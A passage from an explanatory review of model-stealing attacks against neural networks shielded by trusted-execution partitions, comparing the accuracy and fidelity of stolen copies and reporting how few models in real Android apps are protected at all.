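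A copy's accuracy and fidelity can differ. Suppose the victim classifies 80 of 100 pictures correctly. A copy that gets all 100 right has 100% accuracy and 80% fidelity, while a copy that repeats all the victim's answers has 80% accuracy and 100% fidelity. When Liang and colleagues attacked Amazon's facial-expression service using four collections of faces, the KDEF collection gave the highest fidelity and the lowest accuracy.

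Training a copy on a victim's answers seems to limit how closely it can match the victim. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly copied a clothing-picture classifier using the same labelled data. Even when they fixed the starting weights and the order of the training pictures, agreement with the victim reached only 93.7%. On pictures altered to fool the victim, agreement was between 65% and 74%, depending on what they fixed. Small random differences in training lead to networks that are about equally good but make different mistakes.

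Fidelity is therefore a useful sign that weights have leaked. The next table compares the semi-supervised black-box attack with three of the benchmark's attacks on partitions, all on CIFAR-10. The two victim networks were different but almost equally accurate, at 95.75% and 95.47%.

| Attack | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, semi-supervised, 250 queries | 87.98% | 88.79% |
| DarkneTZ, ResNet18 | 87.55% | 88.97% |
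| Serdab, ResNet18 | 93.94% | 96.14% |
| ShadowNet, ResNet18 | 91.58% | 98.24% |

An attacker with plenty of unlabelled pictures could do about as well against a fully shielded model as the benchmark's attacker did against DarkneTZ. The copies built from Serdab and ShadowNet are also more accurate, but they stand out more for how closely they imitate the victim.

Accuracy alone understates the danger of the partition surrogates, especially from adversarial examples, which they nearly always produced successfully. About a third of the attack papers in the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues cover adversarial attacks, but the review found no defence paper that addresses them.

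### Research models and deployed apps

The benchmark's networks are small by current standards, and two of its four datasets consist of images only 32 pixels wide. Most of the language-model experiments used classification tasks, so we can infer little from them about how well a stolen copy would write text or code.

Many models in the apps people actually use have no protection at all. Nayan and colleagues collected about 210,000 Android app packages dating from 2020 onwards and found 16,500 models, about 3,000 of them distinct. They could extract 33.83% of the distinct models just by unpacking the app. Counting duplicates, the figure was 48.81%, and it had been rising. For those models, the choice between DarkneTZ and TEESlice is irrelevant, since the vendor hasn't taken the much easier step of encrypting the file.

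Research attacks also had trouble with real apps. Nayan and colleagues found only 27 different encrypted models in formats that a well-known memory-extraction tool could handle. They tried the tool on ten and recovered no complete, usable model. Some apps blocked the tool, and others required a local bank account or a phone number from a particular country before running the network. These obstacles would slow a large-scale search more than they would slow a determined thief with one target.

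ML-Doctor, the suite that the benchmark used for membership inference, also failed. It takes models in a format from PyTorch, a software library that most researchers use. Only eight of the 3,000 models were in that format, and none of them loaded. The suite did reproduce its published results on the researchers' own networks, so the problem is applying it to deployed models.

Nayan and colleagues tried to apply only one partition, ShadowNet, in practice. They reproduced its results for three of its original networks with an emulated enclave, but could not test it on the models from their collection. To protect a network with ShadowNet, a developer has to convert it to a suitable format, choose the scrambling, split the layers, generate separate weights for the enclave and write two programs to run the halves. A vendor might reasonably decide that a partition is too much trouble even if it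 is secure.

Designers also have an interest in the results of their own tests. After the reversals for SOTER, ShadowNet, ArrowCloak and LoRO, any scheme that nobody else has attacked deserves some suspicion. The benchmark isn't neutral either, because Zhang and colleagues used it to introduce TEESlice and had reason to attack the older designs harder than their own. But they have published their code, so other researchers could rerun the black-box attacks with smaller training steps or unlabelled pictures and see how far the ratios fall.
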